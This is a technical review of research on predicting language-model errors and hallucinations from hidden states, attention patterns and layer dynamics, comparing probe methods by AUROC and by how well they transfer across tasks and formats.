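Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to predict whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and recorded the hidden states that two models produced for each statement. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a logistic regression. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. For OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, it reached an average accuracy of 71% at the 20th of 32 layers and 64% at the last. Giving OPT a few labelled statements and asking it whether a new one was true gave only 54%.

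Many of the false statements were easy to spot, such as one giving hydrogen the atomic number 34, while a model's own mistakes are usually more plausible. Azaria and Mitchell also report good results on statements written by a language model. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied the same kind of classifier to altered statements and concludes that such signals rely on superficial resemblance.

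Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe on labels that can be made without knowing the correct answers. For each question they sampled ten answers, computed the entropy over their meanings, and labelled it high or low. They chose the threshold that minimises the squared differences within the two groups, as a regression tree does when choosing a split. If five questions had entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the threshold would fall between 0.3 and 1.6. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of a single answer. This method needs sampling only for training, while ordinary semantic entropy needs it for every new question.

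The AUROC for predicting high or low entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. In one experiment, each trivia question came with a passage containing its answer. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues then compared how well these semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness predict errors. On tasks they had been trained on, the two did about equally well, with average differences of −2.0 to +2.8 AUROC points. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes were better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They suggest that disagreement is easier to predict from the model's activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. They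 also suggest that correctness probes learn which subjects the model is good at, which doesn't help with new subjects.

Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than the probes did. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) later reduced the number of samples needed for the same performance by 41% on average, which would mean sampling about six answers instead of ten.

The choice of label matters most when a model repeats the same mistake. Suppose it always names Sydney as the capital of Australia:

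| Signal | What it learns to predict | Correct label in this example |
|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | Share of sampled answers that are right | 0% |
| Truth probe | Whether a given statement is true | False for "Sydney is the capital", true for "Canberra is the capital" |
| Semantic entropy probe | Whether sampled answers differ in meaning | Low uncertainty |
| Correctness probe | Whether this answer is right | Wrong |

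A perfect semantic entropy probe would therefore miss this error. Correctness probes are trained on the right label, but consistent mistakes may still be difficult to detect from hidden states. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise patterns among them from the hidden state of one answer. Across four models, the probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

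### Where to read the hidden state

A probe can read the model's state at the end of the question, at the answer, or at the end of the response. The state at the end of the question is available before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to abstain or to pass the question to a stronger model. But that state is the same for every answer the model might sample, so a probe that reads only that state cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

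The last token of the response comes after the answer, but by then the model may be processing punctuation or ending the text. Orgad and colleagues therefore tried probing the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

They compared the positions on trivia, mathematics and WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The first row gives the results from the model's output alone, with the lowest logit among the answer tokens as the confidence.

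| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: pronouns | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe after the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

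Probes did best in every column when they read at the answer, though the gain over the last token ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Position also matters for output signals. For Mistral on trivia, taking the lowest logit over the answer tokens instead of the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. On Llama 3's trivia answers, this simple score came within 0.04 of the best probe and beat the probe that read only the question.

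Newer work also finds that hidden states can add little to output-based signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a combination of output-based signals and raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

Finding the answer tokens takes an extra step. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to locate them, with 96.6% accuracy. It allowed up to five attempts per example and dropped examples where all five failed. A deployed system can't drop a user's question, so it would need a fallback, such as probing the last token.

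On some tasks, hidden states strongly predict correctness even before the model begins its answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. A probe can also predict correctness partway through a model's reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), among responses that hadn't yet stated an answer, hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758.

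### Predicting success from the question alone

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a question-only probe trained on trivia works on other subjects. The study covered six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason. Each model saw three example questions with answers before every new question, and always gave its most probable answer.

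Their probe is even simpler than a logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the question, once for the questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ_true) and once for the others (μ_false). The direction from the second average to the first is w, and the score is how far a new hidden state h lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ:

w = μ_true − μ_false

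score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

For example, if μ_true is (4, 3) and μ_false is (1, −1), then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with hidden state (4, 2) scores (1.5·3 + 1·4)/5 = 1.7. The positive score means the hidden state is closer to the average for questions answered correctly.

For each model, they used 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer. Early layers did poorly, and the best was usually at the middle of the network or later, such as layer 22 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the best layer was near the end. They then trained the probe on other trivia questions and tested it on six datasets:

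- new trivia questions
- the birth years of notable people
- the countries that cities belong to
- simple arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?"
- the winners of Olympic gold medals
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems told as short stories

They compared the probe with two alternatives that don't need hidden states. The first was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The second, called an assessor, was a logistic regression that predicted whether the model would answer correctly from an embedding of the question. The embedding was a general-purpose vector of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model. They trained the assessor on the same trivia questions as the probe. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

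| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models, so the wording of a familiar kind of question already reveals a lot about whether a model will answer it correctly. The comparison isn't quite even, because the assessor's logistic regression is more flexible than the probe's difference of two averages. An assessor using boosted trees did better still on trivia, at 0.86, but usually transferred worse.

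The probe's advantage appears on new subjects, where it beat both alternatives for all six models on cities and birth years, and for five of the six on arithmetic and medals. The exception on arithmetic was Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe. Models have since improved at stating their confidence, so stated confidence may be a stronger baseline today.

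The probe needed little training data. About 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

A probe can rank answers well on a new subject even when its old threshold no longer works. On the cities questions, the probe on Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the threshold chosen on trivia to classify answers as right or wrong, the accuracy was only 50%. A probe trained on cities reached 77%. The scores had probably shifted together, which would keep their order but put most of them on one side of the threshold. A user would need some labelled questions from the new subject to reset the threshold.

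On word problems, the trivia probe's AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601, close to guessing. Training on more trivia questions didn't help. The results on simple arithmetic rule out mathematics itself as the obstacle. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same contrast with P(IK) in 2022, when training on trivia alone gave an AUROC of 0.928 for arithmetic and 0.624 for GSM8K. Probes trained on the word problems themselves did somewhat better, classifying 65% to 67% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probe. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the model answers word problems correctly, but the direction learned from trivia doesn't capture it.

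One possible reason is that success on a word problem depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken when the question ends. The test may also be unrepresentative, because the six models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. Qwen3 1.7B, a much smaller model, solves about 85% of GSM8K problems (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, *What Am I Missing?*, 2026).

Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that these questions scored even lower than those the models answered incorrectly. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers placed the birth of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, ten years too late. The researchers conclude that the direction can be interpreted as confidence, but it could equally reflect how famous the person is, since models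 tend to know more about famous people.

### Why a weighted sum can be enough

A linear probe works only if the hidden states of right and wrong answers tend to lie on different sides of a flat boundary. One reason to expect this is that a language model's logits are themselves weighted sums of its last hidden state, apart from a normalisation step. A weighted sum of that state must therefore be able to pick up anything that affects the choice of the next token. For example, if a model is about to write "I don't know", its last hidden state must give those words high logits.

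Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model's activations should reflect whether a statement is true, because distinguishing true statements from false ones helps the model predict the next words. In training text, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people once believed this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" may be followed by a description of the other planets.

The same argument explains how a model can write a false statement while its hidden state indicates that the statement is false. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that begins a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", perhaps because texts often called Pluto the smallest planet. That opening is hard to finish correctly, and GPT-4 finished it by incorrectly calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet. The hidden state after the whole sentence can reflect information that the model did not use when it chose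 the word "smallest".

### One uncertainty direction or several?

If models represented confidence in a single way, probes trained on different datasets should find roughly the same direction. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) tested this in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, using 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and programming. They trained a logistic regression for each dataset at every layer of nine models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared the weight vectors.

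Most of the vectors were almost at right angles to one another. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a probe trained on one dataset usually worked on that dataset but was close to guessing on the others. The main exceptions were related datasets. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes trained on any of three sets of mathematical word problems worked on all three, and probes for factual questions often worked on other factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found mostly perpendicular directions for their smaller datasets, but the directions for cities and birth years were more alike.

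The angles are weaker evidence than the failures to transfer. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state always have the same value. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then make identical predictions, although their weight vectors are at right angles. Coordinates in real hidden states are often correlated, so two probes can use much the same information with quite different weights. A probe's failure on another dataset is stronger evidence that its direction doesn't capture what matters there. But Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, not AUROC, so the failure might come from a shifted threshold, as with the cities questions.

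The probes' accuracies were moderate, ranging from 58% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. The reported accuracies are only for the best layer on each dataset, which may make them optimistic. Probes on the version trained to follow instructions reached 64% to 89% and transferred better between datasets. Training seems to affect how consistently a model represents uncertainty.

The effect of model size is less clear. Cohen and colleagues found hardly any difference between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent signal in their 70-billion-parameter model. These results don't necessarily conflict, since neither study tested another model of that size.

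### Signals the model may not use

A successful probe shows that hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information to choose its answers. The probe's weights come from labels that the researchers supplied, and the model may have no mechanism that computes the same weighted sum.

Orgad and colleagues found that a model often wrote a wrong answer even when it could produce the right one and its hidden states helped to identify it. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a correctness probe to choose among them, which raised accuracy on all three tasks they examined. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model had no tendency to give the right answer, for example because it gave many different ones. Accuracy improved little on questions the model already answered correctly most of the time.

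Luo and colleagues tried to use such a signal to improve a model's answers. They stopped the model partway through a mathematics problem and had it ask questions about its own solution. A probe used the hidden states before and after each question to predict whether the final answer would be correct. If the predicted chance was 60% or lower for any question, a "teacher", usually the same model, answered the most promising question, and the original model rewrote the doubtful step.

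The probe's predictions were reasonably accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. But the interventions made correct solutions wrong as often as they fixed incorrect ones. Knowing that a solution is probably wrong isn't enough to fix it. On 30 competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 43.3% to 36.7% without extended reasoning and from 80.0% to 81.8% with it, both within the margin of error.

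To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden state along it and observe what the model does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Ferrando and colleagues did this with directions that distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Pushing the hidden states along these directions made a chat model invent facts or refuse to answer, so the model does use them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't run this test on their own correctness direction.

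## What other internal signals of a language model have been used?

Besides training probes on single hidden states, researchers have built uncertainty scores from the model's attention patterns, how its hidden states change from layer to layer, how far apart those states are, and how well one layer's state predicts the next. The table lists what each score requires besides access to the model's internals.

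| Signal | Correctness labels | Several sampled answers | Stored reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | Yes | No | No |
| Spread of attention | No | No | No |
| Chain-of-embedding | No | No | No |
| Similarity to the last layer | No | No | Only to choose an attention head |
| Eleven features of layer updates | Yes | No | No |
| EigenScore | No | Yes, ten | Only for an optional step |
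| Token-level Mahalanobis distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bayesian linear lens | Yes | No | No |

### Attention to the source text

A language model processes each token using information from the tokens before it. Each layer does this through several attention heads, and each head gives the available tokens weights that sum to one.

Models that summarise an article or answer questions about a passage sometimes add details that the text doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suggested that this happens more often when a model attends to its own earlier words instead of the source. For each head, they computed the lookback ratio:

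LR = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

A_source is the average attention weight per source token, and A_new is the average per token the model has already written. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on an article of 100 tokens and 40% on the ten tokens written so far. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.04) = 0.13. The ratio is low even though the article gets most of the attention, because it uses averages per token.

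Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so every token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the source supported the text. GPT-4o labeled the data by marking unsupported passages in 1,000 summaries and 2,655 answers. They compared the ratios with hidden states from layer 28, training on one task and testing on both. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the two choices of training task.

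| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, same task | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| Marked passages, other task | 0.837 | 0.842 |
| Eight-token chunks, same task | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| Eight-token chunks, other task | 0.661 | 0.583 |

Testing on chunks is more realistic, because in practice nobody has marked where an unsupported passage begins and ends. On chunks, the hidden states did much better than the lookback ratios on the task used for training, but the lookback ratios did better on the other task, though neither signal was reliable there.

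The ratios were more useful for choosing between possible continuations. The model wrote eight versions of the next eight tokens, kept the one with the best score, and repeated this until the summary was finished. With a classifier trained on a different set of news summaries, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. With the hidden-state classifier, the share was 48.9%.

### The spread of attention

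Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured how widely each head spreads its attention, which doesn't require a source text. If a head gives token i the weight p_i, its spread is

1 − Σ_i p_i²

The spread of attention is 0 if one token gets all of it and 0.75 if four tokens share it equally. Ostmeier and colleagues average the spread over the tokens of a section of text and then over all heads, a method they call HeadEntropy. A higher average means more uncertainty.

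Their reasoning starts from how training changes attention. An attention head scores each token's relevance, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. The spread of these weights equals the trace of the softmax's Jacobian, which measures how much the weights would change if the scores changed slightly. Focused attention would change little, so they interpret it as a pattern that training has settled. By this reasoning, an answer that depends on widely spread attention is less likely to rest on something the model learned well.

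The test used five checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Between checkpoints, the spread fell more on the trivia questions whose answers had gained the most probability than on the middle 80% of questions. The difference was consistent but tiny, at 0.0035.

Across five models and five datasets, HeadEntropy averaged an AUROC of 0.736 without any training, compared with 0.655 for stated confidence and 0.646 for token entropy. It did best on mathematics (0.879) and worst on fact-checking (0.632). On Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy did better than HeadEntropy. The untrained average of the lookback ratios scored 0.586, but this is a weak version of that method, which normally learns a separate weight for each head.

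The nine baselines didn't include the length of the response. Longer responses have more tokens to spread attention over, and a model may write more on problems that are hard for it, so length could explain part of the result.

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the separate values for each head. On the datasets used for training, its AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.868 for a hidden-state probe. Their figures for hidden-state probes on new datasets are inconsistent. They report an AUROC of 0.739, about the same as untrained HeadEntropy, but also a drop of 0.299 from the 0.868 on the training datasets, which would leave about 0.57.

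### Chain-of-embedding

The hidden states from the first layer to the last form a path, and two answers can reach similar final states by different routes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each layer, which gives a path h_0, h_1, …, h_L. They then compare the length of each step and the angle it turns through with the direct distance and angle between the two ends:

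score = (1/L) Σ_l [ ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_L − h_0‖ − angle(h_l, h_{l+1}) / angle(h_0, h_L) ]

Suppose a path runs from (3, 0) to (0, 4), a direct distance of 5 and an angle of 90° at the origin. If it goes through (3, 4), the steps have lengths 4 and 3, which average 0.7 of the direct distance. The angles are 53° and 37°, which average half the total, so the score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A straight path through the midpoint, (1.5, 2), has the same angles, but each step is 2.5, half the direct distance, so the score is 0. A higher score means more confidence.

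Wang and colleagues chose these directions because correct answers from Qwen2 7B tended to have longer paths and smaller angles. They compare this to people, who are more often right when they think slowly and deliberately. The analogy is loose because every token passes through the same number of layers.

On mathematics, this score had an average AUROC of 0.694 over seven models. A second version, which combines each length and angle into a complex number, reached 0.752, while the best baseline, entropy, had 0.661. The first version did worse than chance on Qwen1.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.384, although the step lengths alone scored 0.749. For this model, the angles must therefore have been related to correctness in the opposite direction to the one the score assumes, which nobody could detect without labelled answers.

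In the other three areas tested (reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension), the better version scored only 0.635 to 0.665. The comparison covered only methods that need no labels, many of which scored close to chance, so it doesn't show whether the path is more informative than an ordinary probe.

### Similarity to the last layer

*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare each token's hidden state at every layer with its final hidden state. In the paper's examples, the similarities for confident answers were steady in the early layers and then converged quickly, while those for uncertain answers fluctuated for longer.

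The method looks for the sharpest bend in the similarity curve, at layer τ, and computes two scores. The stability score is one minus the variance of the similarities up to the bend. The convergence score is the average rise per layer after it. Since the final state has a similarity of 1 to itself, the convergence score simplifies to

(1 − s_τ) / (L − τ)

If the similarity is 0.4 at layer 24 of 32, the score is 0.6/8 = 0.075. Whatever happens between those layers cancels out, so the score can't detect hesitation after the bend, although Bu and colleagues intended it to.

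The method averages the two scores for each token, then combines the results across tokens using the weights of one attention head, chosen because it spreads its attention widely. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.751 for semantic entropy. Giving every token the same weight reduced the method's AUROC to 0.685, so much of its lead in this test came from the attention weights rather than from the path through the layers.

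The two scores also did poorly on their own. For Qwen 7B on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the stability score had an AUROC of 0.511 and the convergence score 0.474, but together they reached 0.767. This can happen if the errors in one score largely cancel those in the other, but Bu and colleagues don't show that this is the reason. They compared their method only with scores based on outputs or repeated sampling, not with a trained probe.

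### Eleven features of the path

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to learn which parts of the path matter. They use only the updates from each layer's feed-forward part, or MLP, which earlier research links to recalling facts. In the table, m_l is the update at layer l, s_l is the sum of the updates up to that layer, and s_L is the sum over all layers.

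| Feature at layer l | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relative size of the update | ‖m_l‖ / average of ‖m_k‖ |
| Share of the path covered | Σ_{k≤l} ‖m_k‖ / Σ_k ‖m_k‖ |
| Agreement with the previous update | cos(m_{l−1}, m_l) |
| Curvature | 1 − cos(m_{l−1}, m_l) |
| Agreement with the sum so far | cos(m_l, s_{l−1}) |
| Closeness of the sum to its final direction | cos(s_l, s_L) |
| Agreement of the update with the final direction | cos(m_l, s_L) |
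| Signed final support | cos(m_l, s_L), written differently |
| Opposition to the final direction | max(0, −cos(m_l, s_L)) |
| Share of the update at right angles to the final direction | √(1 − cos²(m_l, s_L)) |
| Coherence | ‖s_l‖ / Σ_{k≤l} ‖m_k‖ |

Coherence is the distance between the start and end points divided by the length of the path. For example, updates of (3, 0) and (0, 4) cover a path of length 7 but end 5 from the start, so the coherence is 5/7 = 0.71. It would be 1 if both updates pointed the same way. Four of the eleven features only restate a cosine that is already in the table. The classifier is a logistic regression that takes every feature at every layer, which gives it hundreds of inputs, and also uses the largest softmax probability.

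The experiments covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The measure was the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all rejection levels, so lower is better. The features beat the largest softmax probability in 41 of 45 model-dataset pairs. For Qwen2.5 72B, they reduced the average error rate from 7.3% to 5.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 25.6% to 8.8% on HaluSum, which asks about summaries of documents.

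The softmax probability was a weak baseline on HaluSum. A classifier trained on the full hidden states reached 5.7% there and beat the eleven features for all nine models. Eusebi and colleagues write that their features match or outperform this classifier in 24 of the 45 combinations. In their full results, the features do at least as well in ten of these 24 and are less than one percentage point worse in the other 14.

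The features' main advantage is that they are easier to interpret. For example, Qwen2.5 14B gave two MMLU answers a probability of about 0.97 each, but one was wrong. Only the wrong answer's path already pointed in its final direction in the early layers. However, the patterns differ between tasks, so the classifier has to be trained separately for each model and dataset.

### Spread among sampled answers

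EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, replaces the text comparison in sampling-based methods with a comparison of hidden states. The model answers a question ten times, and the method takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. If Σ is the covariance matrix between the K answers, the score is

E = (1/K) ln det(Σ + αI)

The small constant α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero when answers are identical. Suppose the hidden states of two answers each have a variance of 1. Ignoring α, the determinant is 1 − r², where r is their correlation. The score is −1.96 for a correlation of 0.99 and −0.14 for 0.5, so answers that differ more get a higher uncertainty score.

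Hidden states should represent meaning more than wording, so EigenScore doesn't need a second language model to group answers that mean the same thing. In tests on first-generation LLaMA and OPT models, it beat a measure of shared wording by up to 5.6 AUROC points on CoQA and 8.9 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On trivia questions, a score based on token probabilities did best. The baselines didn't include semantic entropy, the most relevant alternative.

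EigenScore also did badly when Wang and colleagues tested it on mathematics, with an average AUROC of 0.479. They suggest that a single hidden state represents a mathematical solution poorly.

Like semantic entropy, EigenScore gives low uncertainty to a mistake that the model repeats every time. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such mistakes by clipping the highest and lowest 0.2% of activations as the model generates text, because they believe extreme activations make it overconfident. They set the clipping limits using stored hidden states from 3,000 recent tokens.

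### Spread within one answer

The spread of hidden states can be measured without sampling multiple answers, but it isn't clear whether a high or low spread indicates an error. *D2HScore* (2025) measures how much the hidden states of an answer's tokens differ within a layer and how much those of its key tokens change between layers. Hallucinated answers tended to have lower values of both, whereas a large spread between sampled answers indicates uncertainty. D2HScore beat other methods that need no training, but this is little evidence of how it compares with a trained probe.

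*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that uncertainty affects the spread of a token's hidden states across layers in some way. For each token, it measures the volume the hidden states span, using the determinant of their covariance matrix, and how much their directions vary, using the circular variance. It also uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The circular variance depends on every pair of layers, whereas chain-of-embedding compares only neighbouring layers.

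### Distance from good answers

The Mahalanobis distance used for image classifiers requires the mean and covariance of the training data. A language model's training data is usually secret and far too large for this, and the model may do badly on parts of it anyway. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the mean and covariance from the tokens of answers that were correct or scored well. The resulting distance measures how much a token's hidden state differs from those in good answers, rather than how unfamiliar that state is.

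One method computes the distance of each token's activations from those of good answers at every layer, then averages over the tokens. A variant also subtracts the distance to a background collection of ordinary text. A token at distance 30 from good answers and 25 from the background scores 5. A rare name at distances 50 and 52 scores −2, so it isn't penalised merely for being unusual.

A linear regression then combines the layers to predict the quality of the answer. Half of the labelled answers are used to compute the means and covariances, and the other half to train the regression. Without this split, the regression would learn from tokens that look unusually close to the centre because they helped define it.

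Earlier density scores, which used one averaged hidden state per answer, did worse than trivial baselines at choosing which answers to reject. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that their trained version substantially improved on existing methods across eleven datasets. Much of the improvement may come from the labels, which many of those methods don't use.

### Predicting one layer from the layer before

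*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) starts from research suggesting that many layers are mostly inactive when a model hallucinates. If so, a simple linear model that predicts each layer's state from the previous one should behave differently for right and wrong answers.

Their method, the Bayesian linear lens, fits two sets of linear regressions, one on questions the model answered correctly and one on questions it answered incorrectly. Each regression predicts how much one coordinate of the hidden state changes at the next layer, and also gives a variance for that prediction. For a new answer, the method compares how well the two sets predict the actual change y:

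ln [ p(y | previous layer, correct) / p(y | previous layer, incorrect) ]

Suppose the first regression predicts a change of 2, the second predicts 5, and both have a variance of 1. If the actual change is 3, the log ratio is −(3 − 2)²/2 + (3 − 5)²/2 = 1.5. The ratio is positive because the actual change is more like the changes in correct answers. A logistic regression then combines the 100 most informative values.

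Dakhmouche and colleagues fitted the regressions on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMLU. The table gives the AUROC. The last three columns each combine one signal with the largest softmax probability. The signal in the last column describes each coordinate's change with a normal distribution that does not depend on the previous layer.

| Model | Largest probability | With hidden states | With the linear lens | With simple distributions |
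|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.773 |

The gain for Qwen3 8B is large because the baseline is weak, and ordinary hidden states provide almost all of it. The simple distributions are at most 0.001 worse than the lens, so predicting one layer from another adds no measurable benefit here.

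Dakhmouche and colleagues also report good results on open-ended trivia, with an AUROC of 0.877 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.829 for semantic entropy. But they replaced the lens with a sparse probe on the model's activations to save computation, so this result is further evidence for probes rather than for the lens.

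## Do probes still work on new tasks and in long texts?

Teams train probes on graded answers, then use them on ungraded ones, often to questions unlike those in training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes performed close to chance on mathematical word problems, and density scores for image classifiers ranked errors poorly on corrupted images. The early language-model probes in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, by CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, generalised poorly from one task to another, and from errors people had edited into a text to errors the model made itself.

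Published results rarely show which features transfer best, because papers tend to change the feature, probe, prompt and labels at once. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied them one at a time.

### Nineteen features under the same conditions

They compared 19 features on five open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The features included hidden states, attention weights, lookback ratios, chain-of-embedding, token-level Mahalanobis distances and output scores such as entropy. Three of the seven datasets had short-answer questions, two had yes-or-no questions and two had multiple-choice questions. They took about 1,000 questions from each dataset and used 80% for training. The probe was linear unless stated otherwise.

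The table gives the AUROC for ten of the features. The first column averages all five models, with training and test questions from the same dataset. The other two columns cover only Qwen3 8B, tested on a different dataset in the same format and on datasets in a different format.

| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
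| Lookback ratios | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the two previous tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Ten highest token probabilities, every layer | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities, last layer | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Token-level Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |
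| Entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |
| Chain-of-embedding, first version | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.474 |

On the dataset used for training, the simplest features worked best. Averaging the hidden states across layers gave an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.809 for keeping each layer's state separate. Adding the largest token probability to the attention-weight features raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.812 to 0.820. Most of the benefit from labeled examples came from the first 128 to 256, and more brought only modest gains.

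The probes ranked predictions well but were poorly calibrated. The average gap between the probe's confidence and its accuracy was 23 percentage points for the averaged hidden state. The smallest gap, for internal variance, was still 15 points.

### From one format to another

Most features transferred fairly well to a new dataset in the same format, but were much less useful when the format changed. The score for lookback ratios fell from 0.821 to 0.547. These ratios depend on how the model splits its attention between the prompt and the answer, and that split probably looks quite different when the answer is a single "yes" instead of a name. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw features contain such task-specific patterns, which a probe with thousands of weights can easily learn.

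Performance hardly fell for the probe on internal variance. Its inputs are three numbers from the same team's *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*. Two measure the spread of hidden states across layers, and the third is the entropy of the output. With only three inputs, a linear probe can fit few of the peculiarities of one format.

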